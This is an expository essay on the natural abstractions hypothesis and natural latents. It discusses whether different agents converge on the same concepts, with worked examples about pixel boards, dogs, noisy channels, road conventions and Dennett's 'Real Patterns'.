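A commenter objected that a new concept may depend on many layers of simpler ones, which an agent with limited time might never learn. If two agents could both learn a concept but only one has a use for it, only that agent will learn it.

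### A board with no latent of its own

*Abstractions are not Natural*, another post from 2024, argues that two systems reach the same abstractions only if they have similar senses, environments, physical constraints and goals. A system with a black-and-white camera, for example, won't form the concept "blue". With all four conditions added, the convergence hypothesis comes close to the trivial claim that identical systems have identical concepts.

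To isolate the effect of goals, the post describes a game on a six-by-six board of pixels. A player moves a cursor and can flip any pixel between black and white. System A scores for black pixels in the top half and white ones in the bottom half. System B scores for white pixels on the outer rim and black ones in the inner four-by-four square. Both must use short programs, so they can't store a separate rule for every pixel. The author expects A to develop the concepts "top half" and "bottom half", and B to develop "rim" and "middle".

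This seems right, but the board is an odd test of natural latents. It starts in a random configuration, so no pixel carries information about another, and the natural latent of every grouping is a constant. The only structure is in the scoring rules, as a commenter noted.

The same commenter then let both systems play on one board. A now has to predict B's moves, so it has a reason to learn "rim" and "middle". In a related case, a spectator sees only a finished board and doesn't know whether A or B played alone. The two ideal boards differ at 18 of the 36 pixels, and the spectator can tell who played from any one of those 18. The player's identity is therefore an exact natural latent between the left and right halves of the board, whatever the spectator's goals.

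Wentworth's idea of a player who doesn't yet know the scoring rule works less well here. A player who might face either rule needs four regions: the top and bottom of the rim, and the top and bottom of the middle. Six suitable rules would be enough to separate all 36 pixels. On a board without structure, uncertainty about goals therefore pushes a player towards recording everything. Such uncertainty can favour a short list of concepts only if the world already has regularities for them to capture.

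In his replies to the post, Wentworth accepted only one of the four conditions, that the environments must be mostly the same. He said that different senses make convergence harder, but people can't see infrared or radio waves and still found both concepts useful as their technology improved. Goals and constraints can differ as long as they reward general-purpose abilities and the systems acquire those abilities. He said that if systems with such differences failed to converge, that would be a standard way to refute the hypothesis.

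Wentworth also expects each environment to have a discrete list of natural abstractions. Weaker agents use different selections from it, and very capable ones can use nearly all of it. An agent can avoid natural abstractions by simulating the fine detail, which is correct but takes an enormous amount of computation, or by using a bad abstraction, which leads to mistakes. He expects reasoning that is both efficient and correct to rely on natural abstractions.

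That makes convergence testable only if someone can measure general ability independently. Otherwise, a defender could dismiss any system with strange concepts as not capable enough. The post raised a similar complaint, that people kept accepting examples of systems that don't converge without counting them against the hypothesis.

One commenter offered deaf-blind people as evidence that senses matter less than the post claims. Some have learned to follow speech by resting a hand on the speaker's face, and they can use the same concepts as everyone else. This is evidence about senses, but these learners also have human brains and other people to teach them.

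### Different dogs, same word

Most people who use the word "dog" have met different dogs. Wentworth and Lorell count 2^(2^8,000,000) ways to sort one-megabyte images into "dog" and "not dog", so learning which one is meant from labelled examples alone would take about 2^8,000,000 examples. Children need only a handful, so they must start from a short list of candidate meanings that is nearly the same as other people's.

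Redundancy would explain how different observers could find the same latent. If X1 is the set of dogs Alice has met and X2 is the set Bob has met, a redundant latent is one that each of them can work out from their own dogs.

But Alice also has to know what to work out. The translation theorem assumes that both agents know the joint distribution of X1 and X2, while Alice has seen only X1. If she has met only firs, she has all the information she needs about trees in general, but she can't tell which of the firs' common features belong to all trees.

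Views of the same thing can also overlap imperfectly. *Approximate Natural Latents Have Exact Prices* imagines Alice and Bob watching a room through cameras in opposite corners. For any latent, the parts that each of them can't get from their own feed obey an exact rule:

I(Λ; X2 | X1) + I(Λ; X1 | X2) = I(Λ; X1, X2) − I(X1; X2) + I(X1; X2 | Λ)

The left side adds what Alice would learn about the latent from Bob's feed to what Bob would learn about it from hers. The right side is the information the latent carries about both feeds, minus the information the feeds share, plus the mediation error. For a coin's bias and two batches of 1,000 flips, the right side is 4.88 − 3.88 + 0 = 1 bit, or half a bit for each batch, as found earlier.

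Observers with different views can have exactly the same concept. For example, Alice's and Bob's pictures differ but share the green stroke exactly. The post's conclusion that this never happens is too broad, though it holds for variables with a joint normal distribution unless their correlation is perfect or zero.

*Introduction Gaussian Natural Latents* previews a result about what such observers lose as their views diverge. Suppose the two views contain several separate features, each correlated between the views to a different degree. For a given mediation error, the best latent explains part of every strongly correlated feature, leaving them all with the same remaining correlation, and ignores any feature whose correlation is below that level.

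If three features have correlations of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and the allowed mediation error is 0.48 bits, the best latent covers the first two and ignores the third. If the observers move apart and the correlations fall to 0.8, 0.45 and 0.2, it covers only the first. According to the post, shared concepts should lose features one at a time in this way, rather than blur. By the post's own account, the world is not even approximately normal in this sense, so the prediction needs testing elsewhere.

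### Two ways of filing the same evidence

Two people can have all the same evidence and still agree only partly because they file it differently. Suppose two kennels keep dogs of the same breed, and Alice and Bob have a photograph and a sound recording from each. Separate fair coin tosses determine five details:

| Detail | Where it shows |
| --- | --- |
| The breed | All four items |
| Colour or black-and-white film | Both photographs |
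| Clear or muffled microphone | Both recordings |
| Calm or excited dogs at the first kennel | The first kennel's photograph and recording |
| Calm or excited dogs at the second kennel | The second kennel's photograph and recording |

Alice sorts the items into piles by kennel. Her natural latent consists of the breed, the film and the microphone, because both piles reveal all three. Bob puts the photographs in one pile and the recordings in the other. His natural latent consists of the breed and the mood at each kennel. Each latent is exact and carries 3 bits, but they share only the breed.

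Bob's latent would determine Alice's if it mediated between her piles, but her piles still share the film and the microphone once he knows the breed and the moods. The mediation error is 2 bits, and Bob's latent leaves exactly 2 bits of uncertainty about Alice's. The bound from the uniqueness proof still applies when two agents divide the observables differently. If Alice's latent is exactly natural over her piles, Bob's uncertainty about it is at most the mediation error of his latent over those piles.

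The breed isn't a natural latent for Alice or Bob, even though it is the obvious thing for them to have a word for. Alice's piles share 2 bits of information that the breed doesn't explain, and so do Bob's. The things two observers can both talk about may therefore be only part of each one's natural latent. Condensation would keep all five details apart, provided Alice and Bob took the four separate items as their given variables.

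### When the probabilities almost match

*Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (Wentworth, 2024) shows that even observers who agree on the division can find enormously different latents if they disagree slightly about the probabilities.

Suppose a message of one million random bits, X1, goes into a channel, and X2 comes out. X2 is a perfect copy of X1 if the channel works, and a million unrelated random bits if it is broken. Alice assigns a probability of 2^−50, about one in a quadrillion, to the channel being broken. Bob assigns the same probability to it working.

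The Kullback–Leibler divergence between Alice's and Bob's distributions is about 50 bits in either direction, which is small for a system of two million bits. But Alice can use the whole message as her latent, with an error of about 2^−30 bits, while Bob can use a constant with about the same error, so their latents differ by a million bits. Longer messages and smaller doubts make both latents more accurate and the difference between them larger, so no bound proportional to the divergence can hold.

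Although fifty bits is relatively small, Alice and Bob disagree about almost everything that is likely to happen, but a little evidence would change that. If Bob checked the first 60 bits of the message and they all matched, he would favour a working channel by about 1,000 to 1. A commenter questioned whether this sensitivity is a fault, since a short abstract describing a decisive experiment can change how researchers think about the whole brain.

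Another suggestion in the comments was that a realistic agent would keep a separate latent for each hypothesis. That works well here if the latent is the message when X1 and X2 match, and "no match" otherwise. For both Alice and Bob, this latent has a redundancy error of about 5 × 10^−14 bits and an even smaller mediation error. They can therefore use the same rule and disagree only about whether there will be a match. Even for someone who thinks the channel is equally likely to work or not, the redundancy error would be only 1 bit.

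*A Robust Natural Latent Over A Mixed Distribution* proves a related theorem about mixtures. If a latent stays approximately natural whatever weight each distribution gets in the mixture, it is also approximately natural for each distribution alone. The matching rule stays approximately natural under every weighting, but the whole message does not, because X2 no longer reveals X1 when the channel is probably broken.

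Wentworth considered measuring closeness differently, adding robustness to the definition of a natural latent, and assuming a single true distribution that both agents try to learn. In July 2024, he added a general bound to *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures*. Under this bound, latents built by resampling stay close when the distributions are close, but the bound grows with the number of observables, and he called it mediocre.

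In 2025, he still listed approximate agreement as a weakness of the translation theorem. He mentioned a version based on the lengths of computer programs as a way around it, but a commenter replied that this version requires both agents to observe the same data.

Random noise causes a milder problem. *Two classical answers to what do two variables share* (2026) describes a coin toss and a copy that is replaced with a fresh toss 1% of the time. Like the noisier copy discussed earlier, this pair has no exact natural latent, although the variables share 0.955 bits. The post calls this essentially the same problem as the tiny mixtures. But here the original toss is still an approximate latent, with an error of only 0.045 bits, so two people who disagree about whether there is any noise have no trouble understanding each other.

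### Which latents are worth having?

Even if all observers had the same list of natural latents, they would still have to choose from it. Robert Adragna points out that every subset of a collection of dogs may have its own latent, such as one for grey dogs with three legs. A collection of twenty dogs has more than a million subsets, so no system could learn all the latents.

Some of this abundance is only apparent. If someone picks out dogs because they are grey, their colour is already known, so greyness adds nothing to the latent. The group needs its own concept only if its members have something in common besides their colour.

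Wentworth suggested that latents spread over more of space and time are more likely to matter. The features common to cats show up all over the Earth, while one cat's genome shows up only in that cat's cells. He treated this as a starting assumption that an agent would drop if it kept meeting one particular cat.

A commenter argued that a mouse has to escape the cat in its house every time, so knowledge of that cat may be worth more to it than knowledge of anything cats have in common worldwide. The commenter also noted that an agent should ignore most latents, including those of obscure microbes, and some microbes are far more widespread than cats. Wentworth's exception for nearby cats covers the mouse's case, but it makes the choice of latents depend on where the observer lives and what threatens it.

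Other commenters proposed ranking latents by what they allow an agent to do. For example, an agent can move a whole gear by pushing one tooth. Pressure has effects throughout physics, while the point with half the American population on either side of it, an example credited to the philosopher Daniel Dennett, has hardly any. Perhaps the world has a small number of latents that give an agent this much influence, and agents with very different long-term goals all want to control them.

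Soto found this circular, because calling a variable useful for controlling other variables assumes that we already care about those others. He added that counting how many variables it controls doesn't help, because one can always define more variables for any given variable to affect.

### Changing the law and redescribing it

Wentworth and Lorell argue that laws can be natural abstractions even though people make them up, because an individual can't change a law by thinking about it differently. Police, courts and ordinary people all act on the same laws, so an alien who studied these people would find the laws in any natural latent over them. Wentworth and Lorell leave the mediation condition aside in this example, because people have much in common besides laws.

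The side of the road a country drives on is a simple example of a latent, with each driver as an observable. If one driver starts calling left "right" and right "left", the latent stays the same, because this only relabels one observable, like measuring a distance in cubits instead of metres. If the whole country switches sides, as Sweden did in 1967, the latent takes a new value. If every driver starts choosing a side at random, the latent disappears. Both changes require people to behave differently.

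But this argument assumes that drivers remain the observables. Someone who recorded only whether each driver used the same side of the road as the next couldn't tell which side it was, even though the drivers' behavior hadn't changed. Wentworth and Lorell's reply works against the idea that concepts are arbitrary labels for the same data, but it doesn't show that every observer must divide the data into drivers.

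### Dennett's black bars

In *Real Patterns* (1991), Dennett defended a similar middle position on whether patterns, including beliefs, are real. He argued that a pattern exists in data if some description of the data is shorter than a dot-by-dot list, whether or not anyone has found that description. Creatures with other senses or interests might notice real patterns that humans miss.

His example is a picture with ten rows of ninety dots, in which ten black dots alternate with ten white ones to make five black bars. He then adds noise by printing some of the dots in the wrong colour. A dot-by-dot list takes 900 bits. If 10% of the dots are wrong, describing the bars and listing the errors takes about 422 bits plus a short rule. If half the dots are wrong, the rule saves nothing, and there is no longer a pattern.

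Dennett accepted that two people could see different patterns in the same data, one perhaps simpler but with more exceptions than the other. Both patterns can be real, and which one each person should use depends on their practical needs. Alice and Bob are in much the same position with their photographs and recordings, since both of their latents capture something real.

His test compares every description with the same list of dots, but a natural latent also depends on what the observer expects. Suppose 10% of the dots are wrong, and an observer doesn't know whether the bars start with black or white. Any single row almost certainly reveals the starting colour, so that colour is very nearly an exact natural latent over the ten rows. For an observer who already knows where the black bars will be, the rows differ only in their random errors, and the natural latent is a constant.
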